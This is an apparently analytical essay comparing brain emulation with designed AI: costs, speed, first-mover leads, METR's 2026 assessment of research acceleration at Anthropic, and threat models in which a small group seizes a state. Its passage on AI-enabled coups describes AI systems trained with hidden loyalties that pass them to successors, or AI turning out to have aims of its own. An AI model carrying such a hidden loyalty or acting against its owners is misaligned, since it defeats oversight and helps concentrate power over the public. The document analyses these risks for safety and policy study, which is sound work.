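Consulting the founder might be less reliable than it sounds. After 500 years, she would need a long education to understand the question, and that education might change her mind. The officials who briefed her would strongly influence her answer. If they didn't like it, they could delete that copy, start a fresh one and rephrase the question, repeating the process until they got the ruling they wanted. Public records of every consultation would make this harder, but only if somebody outside the institution was free to read them and complain.

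A saved dictator has a similar problem. His views may change over the centuries if he runs without resets, but if his staff reset him every year, he depends on them to tell him what has happened since he was saved. He might not trust other copies of himself either, because each would have his ambition and an equally good claim to rule.

The forum post *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* questions how a tyranny could survive for more than a hundred generations. A commenter suggested that a regime might use genetic engineering to make people docile, or mind-reading to find rebels early. A regime with emulated officials might need neither, because its police in the hundredth generation could be copies of the same person as its police in the first, although the people they ruled would have changed. Bostrom and Shulman would rather people avoided making many permanent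 choices early on, especially choices that remove the desire to reverse them.

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson raised doubts about large-scale coordination that count against some of these scenarios more than others. He argued that even minds with identical values can coordinate badly. A copy running the tax office and another running the army will read different reports and may work against each other while pursuing the same goal, so a government of copies would still need budgets, courts and chains of command. Hanson also expected values to diverge as parts of a large system adapted to local conditions, and thought it might take substantial resources to find and remove the differences.

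These problems would hardly affect joint inspection, which is a short, narrow task for copies that don't need to share the other side's values. They would be serious for a coalition trying to grow into a world government while other states competed with it, but they matter less once a singleton exists. Hanson's reasoning is about which organisations win against others, and a world government without rivals could stay in power for centuries even if it were wasteful and badly coordinated.

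## Would the leader use emulated researchers to build designed AI?

A government run by copies could last for centuries only if nobody built a more capable kind of mind, and the copies might well build one themselves. Designed AI doesn't have to preserve a particular person, so engineers could keep improving it long after emulations reached their limits.

Salamon and Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that a world with emulations would end up either with AGI or with a lasting halt to research on it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is designed AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They reasoned that if human researchers can design such an AI, emulated researchers can do it faster.

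The leader would have a strong financial reason to go on to designed AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulated thought would cost orders of magnitude more than thought by AI systems, and that even distilled emulations would probably never be competitive. On 2026 hardware, 20 copies of an emulated researcher would need about 400,000 chips. If an AI that was equally good at research needed 20 chips, the same hardware could run 20,000 of them. The leader could forbid its own copies to work on designed AI, but it couldn't forbid its rivals, who would have no emulations and a strong reason to try.

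### Emulation as a platform for safer AI

Salamon, who gave the talk, thought reaching emulation first would probably improve the odds of designed AI turning out well, mainly because it would give researchers more time. The United States was about four years ahead with the atomic bomb. If a project had a similar lead in emulation, and its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before anyone caught up.

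| Head start | At 5 times real time | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 subjective years | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 years | 20 subjective years | 400 | 4,000 |

Only the first column is realistic on anything like 2026 hardware.

Computers would also seem to improve more slowly to emulations. Salamon and Shulman pointed out that emulations speed up along with the computers they run on, which would make it easier for them to keep track of the AI programs they were testing. Even if emulations ran at a constant five times real time, chips that become 30% more cost-effective each calendar year would improve by only about 5% each subjective year.

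Their other arguments concern the kind of mind doing the work. People already know roughly how other people behave, so a project could plan its tests and safeguards before the first emulation existed. Emulations might also be more patient than ordinary people, since they could expect to live with the results for a very long time. This last suggestion is speculative, and it is less plausible for copies that expect their owners to delete them within the hour.

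### What five subjective years would buy

With a one-year head start at five times real time, the leader's year might go like this:

| Calendar time | Work | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 10 | Watch the first copies for signs of instability | about 1 year |
| Weeks 11 to 39 | Design the AI and ways to control it | 2.8 years |
| Weeks 40 to 52 | Train and test the final system | 1.25 years |

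Nobody knows how long careful work on a very capable AI would take, but 2.8 years seems short. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and more than five years passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers still have no dependable way to check such a system's goals.

The schedule is also tighter than the subjective figures suggest, because researchers who think faster don't make a training run finish sooner. If each run takes three calendar months, the project can fit in four runs, one after another. Each run would feel like 15 months of waiting to the emulations, or 250 years at a thousandfold speed-up. Thousands of subjective years would therefore help most with mathematical theory, and much less with finding out how a trained system behaves. Training would also compete with the copies for chips.

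In that year, twenty copies would live through a combined 100 subjective years. If they worked seven days a week, they would do the work of about 140 ordinary employees, and a large AI company could hire that many people instead. The copies might be more trustworthy than new employees, but copies of one engineer would be poor at checking each other's safety work because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

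More research time makes AI safer only if the leader spends it on safety. A state that wanted a decisive strategic advantage might use all five subjective years to build a more capable system sooner, especially if it thought a rival was close behind.

### Bostrom's second transition

The world goes through one dangerous transition if designed AI comes first, but two if emulations arrive first and designed AI follows. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's analysis of whether two smaller dangers would be better than one large one.

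He considers three reasons to think emulations would be safer than designed AI, and has doubts about each:

- People understand human minds better than artificial ones. But they would understand altered emulations much less well, and engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand.
- Emulations would inherit human values. But a copy good enough to do a job might not be accurate enough to keep its original's values, and human values aren't always kind.
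- The change might be slower, which would give people longer to respond. But it would also make it more likely that several powers ended up competing, which Bostrom thinks is bad. And if a modelling breakthrough came when hardware was already plentiful, the change might not be slow at all.

The second transition should be gentler than a direct jump to designed AI. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control it. For example, an AI running at 50 times human speed would be only ten times faster than emulated overseers running at five times human speed. Emulations cleverer than ordinary people might also be better at the control problem, which is how to make sure that a very capable AI does what its makers intend.

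Bostrom also says that emulations could extend the frontrunner's lead, perhaps by enough for it to develop designed AI without much interference. A lead in emulation that was too short to win a war might still be long enough to produce a lead in AI. For that to happen, the leader would need many copies or very fast ones, and its rivals could not already have developed designed AI themselves.

Some invented percentages show how the two risks combine. Suppose that going straight to designed AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the arrival of emulations has a 5% chance, and the later arrival of AI a 10% chance, the total is:

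1 − (0.95 × 0.90) = 14.5%

Emulation has then made the world safer. But if it cuts the risk from AI only to 18%, the total risk is about 22%, slightly worse than going straight to AI. Because emulation is itself dangerous, it lowers the total only if it cuts the risk from AI to below about 16%.

An attempt at emulation could also produce neuromorphic AI instead, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying a person. Bostrom thinks this would probably be bad. If neuromorphic AI carried a 30% risk and more than about 35% of attempts at emulation produced it, trying would be worse than not trying, even with the favourable figures above.

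Bostrom finds it unclear whether the two transitions together are safer than one. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thinks the case for promoting emulation is better for someone who:

- is pessimistic about people solving the control problem
- worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and competition between several powers
- expects emulation and designed AI to arrive at about the same time
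- wants superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

The condition about timing presumably matters because, if it is met, a modest push could change which technology comes first. The condition looks hard to meet now because designed AI is advancing quickly and the most optimistic date for human emulation is the late 2040s.

Salamon mentioned a different sequence, in which a limited AI helps to create emulations, which then build a more advanced AI. But the leader in AI would have to wait for the emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, emulation would take about six months at best and quite possibly more than a year. Even superintelligent AI couldn't speed up much of the laboratory work. Few governments in a race would hold back their best AI for a year so that emulated people could supervise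 it.

### Partial emulations might help AI developers first

Critics of emulation research fear that nobody would reach a second transition. To emulate a person, a project must first learn to emulate parts of a brain, and AI developers could use those parts long before the project finished. Even an accurate model of how a single neuron learns might be useful to them.

The leak could happen in stages:

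1. Researchers work out how a mouse's cortex learns, and publish the method or lose control of it.
2. An AI company builds a similar network with far more neurons, without copying any particular mouse's memories.
3. The company fills the gaps in the model with machine learning, training it to be useful and ignoring whether it still works like a brain.
4. The result outperforms existing AI while the emulation project is still years away from a person.

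On this view, emulation research does harm from the time it solves the first few per cent of its problems until it has solved nearly all of them. Only a finished human emulation brings the benefits that Salamon and Shulman hoped for.

The emulation project would also be tempted to fill gaps with machine learning, because the brain's learning rules are so hard to observe and it's easier to find a rule that works than the one a human brain uses. A model trained this way might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly turn into something else. The project could avoid this danger by leaving out learning, but the resulting mind might be no more useful than a language model.

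The critics think a leak would matter even though AI has advanced quickly without much help from neuroscience. They argue that human emulation is worth pursuing only if an emulated person can do something that designed AI can't. A project close to finishing one must therefore be close to putting that ability into a computer, where AI developers could take it. This is a good reply to anyone who wants emulations for their superior intelligence. It's weaker against a state that wants them for their loyalty, because an AI developer can't extract a particular engineer's loyalty to her country from a model of a mouse brain.

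A leading project might give up on emulation for the same reason. If it learned at the mouse stage how to build much better AI, it would gain little by spending billions of dollars to scan a person, unless it especially wanted staff it could trust.

### Flourish and Astera

Investors are already funding attempts to learn from the brain in this way. The critics' main example is Flourish, a start-up led by Thomas Reardon, who previously led the work on Meta's Neural Band. It was discussing a $2.5 billion valuation in April, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). By June it had raised $500 million at that valuation, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The $500 million is probably more than the world would spend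 on emulation in a decade at the current rate.

Flourish wants to build AI that uses much less power. It says a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. Reardon blames the structure of AI models more than the chips, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. So the company wants to learn the brain's methods and doesn't need to copy any particular person's brain. One of its neuroscientists has talked about collecting data at several scales to help discover the brain's core algorithm.

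The Astera Institute has similar plans. Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, promised over $1 billion in the coming decade for brain-inspired AI, with safety among its stated aims. The two teams will work closely together, and Astera expects principles found in the brain to guide the design of AI.

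This funding shows that AI developers would use a partial emulation if they could, but it doesn't show that this would work. The critics accept that neuroscience has given AI few ideas so far, and they attribute this to how little neuroscientists understand. They also accept that if a company like Flourish found the brain's learning methods first, an emulation project would have little left to leak. It might then be worth racing to finish a human emulation before the company finished its AI.

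### Could one project keep every step secret?

The critics find it implausible that a single sealed project would reach a human emulation without releasing anything along the way, although this is possible in theory. The work would take many years and many kinds of specialist, some of whom would leave and take methods with them. Any tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. The project also couldn't scan a brain and run it without learning how it works, because engineers need partial models to find out what an emulation can leave out.

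They are probably right about the development process as a whole, since researchers now publish their work on flies, fish and mice. A project that relied on those results and hid only the last step would have much less to conceal. But AI developers would have had the same results for years.

The effect of the leaks is harder to judge. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would bring that AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress. At the same rate, $10 billion would bring it forward by about three months. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of a discovery that brings AI forward by a thousand days also averages one day, and the critics are worried about that sort of discovery.

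### Byrnes on mapping the brain

Some parts of emulation research may help AI safety more than they help AI developers. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, makes this case for connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. He sees the cortex as a large learning system, and the hypothalamus and brainstem as the source of many of the drives that steer it. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what a brain has learned, much as a file of AI weights does, and gives only indirect clues about how it learned.

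The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Researchers have studied a few closely, such as those that control hunger, but have neglected most of the others. A map would help them work out where compassion and other social instincts come from, and AI designers might then be able to build something similar into their systems. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, add that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward and self-control. They think today's training methods mainly change an AI's outward behaviour and seem to leave its inner drives unchanged.

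This is a good argument for mapping, but it doesn't show that the larger plan of reaching emulation first would work. Byrnes himself expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AI, and that somebody probably would. AI developers could use artificial substitutes for the parts they didn't understand. An emulation project might still need data missing from a wiring map and have to translate a person's memories into a form that suits computer chips.

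The gap would be smaller if complete human wiring maps were already in storage when researchers gained the understanding needed to use them. Byrnes thinks a project with very good secrecy and some luck might then have "a few years" in which emulations existed and brain-like AI didn't. If the emulated researchers ran at five times real time, three years would give each of them 15 subjective years to work on designed AI. A state that hoped for this would have to pay for the scans long before it knew how to run them.

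## Is the first-mover advantage larger with brain emulation or with designed AI?

A lead in designed AI is probably worth more than a lead in brain emulation. Designed AI workers need far less computing power than emulated ones and work faster, and engineers have more freedom to improve them. However, an emulation project would probably have fewer rivals close behind, and it might have better reason to trust its workers.

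| | Brain emulation | Designed AI | Bigger advantage for the first owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per worker | about 20,000 H100-equivalents | 8 to 16 for one copy of a leading 2026 model | Designed AI |
| Top speed | about 5 times real time | often 100 times human speed or more at writing | Designed AI |
| Room for improvement | small, because engineers must preserve the person | large | Designed AI |
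| Ease of theft | huge template, and the person may refuse to work | smaller file that works for anyone | Emulation |
| Visibility to rivals | scanning plant is hard to hide | data centres are visible, but progress inside them isn't | Designed AI, slightly |
| Reliability of loyalty | a known person, if the copy is accurate | depends on imperfect training | Emulation, for now |
| Likely competitors | few | several near the front, many more months behind | Emulation |

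The largest difference is in computing power. An emulation has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, whereas designers can make an AI model as small as its tasks allow. A project with 1% of the world's 2026 chips could run 20 emulations or 25,000 to 50,000 copies of an AI model.

Emulations are limited in speed because thousands of chips must finish each tiny step together. AI models don't have this constraint. A model that writes 60 tokens (fragments of words) a second finishes a 2,000-word memo in under a minute. A person might need four hours, and an emulation running at five times real time would need about 48 minutes. The AI loses some of this lead when it has to reason at length before writing.

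Hanson assumed in *The Age of Em* that people would understand brains too poorly to reorganise emulations usefully, beyond a few tweaks. AI engineers don't have this limit, so a leader's research can keep producing improvements for longer, but a rival also has more chances to find a better design and overtake the leader.

An AI model is easier to steal than an emulation template, and it won't resist being used by whoever steals it. If a company sells access to its model, customers can also train their own models on its answers. An emulation project that kept its copies to itself would avoid this problem.

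According to Grace's summary of his book, Bostrom expected any route other than AI to need a large project, while a small team might build AI by combining published ideas. He thought large projects were easy to monitor and small secret ones hard to trace. The leading AI companies have since become enormous, so rivals know who they are and where their computers are. But rivals can't tell how good an unreleased model is from the size of a data centre, whereas they could estimate roughly when a scan will finish from the size of the scanning plant. This would put the leader in emulation at a disadvantage compared with the leader in AI, unless modelling were the last technology to be developed.

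The entry for loyalty is the least certain in the table. A project can choose a person with a long record and test her copies, but small errors in the learning rules might leave them in a state resembling drunkenness or madness. Even a perfect copy would be in circumstances no human has ever faced. Researchers can inspect an AI model's internal state more easily than a brain's, and they can retrain the model if they find something wrong, but they still can't reliably predict what it will do in a situation its training didn't cover.

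Emulation has less competition than designed AI. It is still a tiny field, and a human scan may be too expensive for most projects. In designed AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index of ability in October 2026. Another Anthropic model and one from OpenAI shared first place. The first emulation project might well have a longer lead in months than the first designed AI project, although each month would be worth less.

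### What an hour of work costs

The 2026 hardware estimate allows a direct cost comparison. The last row below uses its price of $2 per chip-hour and its figure for the number of chips one AI copy needs.

| Worker | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| Emulation at real time | $40,000 |
| Emulation at five times real time | $8,000 |
| Human specialist | $200 |
| One copy of a leading 2026 AI model | $16 to $32 |

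The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the AI. The gap looks even wider for a single piece of writing. At 2026 prices, an AI company charges a few cents to generate a 2,000-word memo. Running an emulation for several hours to write the same memo would cost roughly a million times as much.

These comparisons are uneven, especially the one involving the memo. It compares the price of some text with the price of several hours of expert thought, and it leaves out the cost of whatever the AI reads or works through before writing and of the time someone spends checking the result. The AI's low price is also irrelevant if only the expert could have written a good memo.

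One copy of an AI model is also not equivalent to one specialist, since it may do better at some tasks and fail at others however long it runs. The count of copies understates what the AI can do, because a single copy can serve many users at once. But the count may be too high for future models, because models are growing. If each copy of a future model needed 100 chips, the emulation's hardware would run only 200 copies, and each would cost $200 an hour, as much as the specialist.

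Comparing emulations with designed AI at 2026 prices is fair even though emulations will probably arrive decades later, because both will run on the same cheaper chips. General progress in hardware therefore won't close the gap between them, and emulations would need savings of their own. Even at one byte per synapse, a copy would fill about 2,100 chips, at least 130 times as many as a current AI model needs.

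One reason to expect some gap to remain is that evolution had to build the brain from living cells, and much of what the brain computes is unrelated to abstract thought. A faithful copy includes all of that, while an AI designer can leave it out. An emulation therefore makes economic sense only for work that needs a particular person, or at least a human mind.

### Would the change be slower with emulations?

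*Superintelligence*, as summarised in *Superintelligence 27*, gives two reasons why emulation might transform the world more gradually than designed AI. Emulations might use computers less efficiently, so existing hardware could run fewer of them when the technology first worked. They would also be much like people, only faster and more numerous, while a designed AI might be cleverer in ways no person is.

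The 2026 hardware figures strongly support the first reason, since all the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations. The second reason holds as long as nobody learns how to improve a brain substantially.

Bostrom was unsure whether the change would be slower, or whether a slower change would be entirely good, since it would make competition between several powers more likely.

Grace added that emulation could be the faster of the two, because there is an unusual reason to expect it to progress abruptly. Presumably she meant that an emulation is worth little until it works as a person. A model with 95% of the necessary parts might produce only noise, while adding the last 5% would make it able to work as an engineer. Designed AI has been useful at many levels of ability, so its customers and rivals have watched it improve. Emulation could therefore arrive more suddenly. It could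 still spread more slowly, because each copy needs so many chips, and the first owner would then surprise its rivals but wait a long time for enough hardware to run many copies.

### Can a slow change still produce a winner?

In his 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual change could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He started from Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that in the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and technology projects often have leads of that length.

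In practice, no country got 30 years ahead, because ideas leaked. Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the plans out. Kokotajlo expected one company to be better at guarding its ideas for a year or two than a whole economy would be for decades. He put the chance of a single project gaining a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

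Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew a key step of this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company that has kept 300 ideas to itself is three years ahead if its rivals find 100 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead if they find 1,000. Faster shared progress therefore shortens leads, and a leader can stay years ahead only if it produces much of the progress itself.

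He didn't abandon the conclusion altogether. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start might still win, and that a small group could gain control of a powerful state without defeating it. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but didn't think a company could.

The correction affects emulation in two opposite ways. A leader that kept its copies private would do nearly all the world's research done by emulations, so rivals would share little of that progress. But if designed AI was already doing most research, it would speed up the leader and its rivals alike, and twenty copies of an engineer would hardly affect who was ahead.

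Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world, and he called this lower level of capability a "major strategic advantage". He also described how AI systems could gain power gradually, as firms and governments gave them more decisions to make to keep up with competitors that already had. Either outcome could happen even if change were slow. An emulation project with a few dozen excellent hackers could also do great harm without being able to take over the world, but people would be less likely to hand over their economy to emulations that cost $8,000 an hour.

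### Do leads in designed AI grow or close?

Designed AI is the closest real test of what happens when someone owns skilled labour they can copy. One way to measure the leading developers' advantage is to compare them with open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download and run.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) behind at release. These lags show no clear trend.

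Extrapolating from a single test can mislead. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to one popular index and projected that the gap would disappear on 3 December 2026. He also fitted a line to the average gap over 18 benchmarks, which was almost flat at just under five months. Raschka happened to measure the gap on the predicted day, using a related index, and it was still three months.

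The gap is wider in some fields that matter for security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the best closed models from half a year earlier.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. The leaders' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so their models could handle tasks this many times longer:

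2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74

For comparison, a one-year lead in a technology that doubles every two years gives an advantage of only 1.4 times, so a short lead in designed AI could be worth more than a long one in emulation. By Mozilla's figures, though, open-weight models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months.

The commercial value of a lead has also been short-lived, so a company can stay ahead only by replacing its best product every few months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two open-weight models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual revenue.

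All these comparisons use publicly available models. The leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so their real leads could be longer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so without AI the pace might have been about 1.2 times the old one. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

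Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. That could suggest that Anthropic was pulling away from the others, but METR noted that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

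The effect on a race depends on when the rivals speed up. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead at the old pace and then works twice as fast for a year.

| When the rival also doubles its pace | Progress separating them after a year, in months at the old pace | Time the rival needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 16 months |
| On reaching the leader's starting level, four months later | 8 | 4 months |
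| At the same time as the leader | 4 | 2 months |

In the middle row, the rival stays four months behind, but those four months contain twice as much progress. The last row shows the effect that Kokotajlo had overlooked. The public record looks most like the middle row, since open-weight developers have stayed several months behind while the front has moved faster, so they must have accelerated too. However, nobody outside the companies can rule out the first row for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

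Anthropic also acted like a leader protecting its ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A developer's pace seems hard to judge even from inside. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. A foreign government judging the leader's progress from outside would be much less accurate.

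So far, owning copyable labour has helped the leading AI companies accelerate but hasn't given any of them a lasting monopoly. An emulation leader might keep its lead longer, since it needn't sell anything and would have fewer imitators. But METR measured a company with very large numbers of AI workers, and an emulation project with 20 copies probably wouldn't speed up as much.

### A workforce loyal to one person

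In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a state, because it could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. They were most worried about three situations:

- A head of state or company openly makes the AI workforce obey one person.
- Someone builds a hidden loyalty into AI systems that everybody else thinks are safe.
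- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Shulman described much the same danger with copied soldiers. Designed AI makes it more urgent because it could fill far more posts than emulations could. All the world's AI chips in 2026 could run either about 2,000 emulations or a few million copies of an AI model. An army of either kind would still need robots to replace human soldiers.

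The two technologies also give a plotter different kinds of control. With emulations, he has to find someone who already supports him or keep pressuring fresh copies of someone until one agrees, because nobody knows how to write a new loyalty into a brain. With designed AI, a developer could train the loyalty in, and a secretly loyal system that helped build its successors might pass that loyalty on. But training often fails to carry over to new situations, and a coup would be very new. The AI might refuse at the critical moment or turn out to have aims of its own.

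Davidson and his co-authors recommended that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. Audits and shared access would also work for emulations, but developers could secure refusal only by emulating a person who would refuse, and someone plotting a coup would choose a different person.

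### What remains if designed AI comes first?

Hanson, in describing an economy run by emulations, assumed that designed AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived. That would leave a long period of widespread demand for emulated labour. This assumption now looks very weak, because AI is already speeding up AI research in 2026 and human emulation is unlikely before the late 2040s.

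If designed AI comes first, it will probably do most of the neuroscience that emulation needs, leaving mainly the physical work of staining and scanning. Any state with advanced AI could use it this way, so more countries could compete than today's tiny field suggests. The leader in AI would have the best chance of emulating a brain first, but its emulations would be a by-product of its existing lead in AI.

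To run one emulated person on 2026 hardware, the owner would also have to switch off at least 1,250 copies of an AI model. It is hard to see why anyone would make that trade for engineering or intelligence analysis. A rival without emulations would be at little disadvantage, because its own AI would be doing the same jobs.

Emulation makes more sense for a few positions of trust. A ruler might want copies of a loyal friend to watch the people who train the AI, or a copy of himself to rule after his death. A hundred emulations would cost about $35 billion a year, which a large state could afford. Living officials with AI assistants could do most of this work for much less, but they can't be copied, and they retire and die. Emulation's remaining advantage is therefore mostly in helping a ruler keep control of a state, and much less in helping that state outproduce or outfight others.

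### What would restore emulation's advantage

An enforced halt to AI development could reverse the comparison, but only if it lasted until emulation arrived. If governments stopped AI before it could do most of the neuroscience, emulation would still be decades away, and a halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If they stopped it later, when existing AI could deliver emulation within a year, the halt would need to last only that year. But that AI would be much cheaper than an emulation and would compete for the same work unless the halt also banned its use.

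A halt to AI development might also stop emulation by accident. The obvious way to enforce a halt is to limit large clusters of chips, and an emulation needs about 20,000 chips close together. Inspectors would have to make an exception for emulations, then make sure that nobody was training AI on the same machines. The emulated people might be the most likely to break the ban, since some of them would be AI researchers.

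Far cheaper emulations would matter in any scenario. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation applied to emulations and each needed only 15 chips, a copied expert would cost about as much to run as an AI model, and the owner could have thousands of experts it had reason to trust. A new kind of very cheap, fast memory would also help emulations more than AI models, because emulations are limited by storage. But fitting emulations onto fewer chips might not restore the advantage for long, since engineers who learned how to fit a human mind onto 15 chips would probably also have learned how to design a better mind.

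Designed AI might also stop improving before it has the judgment that long, unfamiliar projects require, or it might act against its owners so often that no government would trust it with weapons or research on its own successors. In either case, a workforce of emulations of known people would be worth having even at 40 times a specialist's wage, provided they were still sane after copying.
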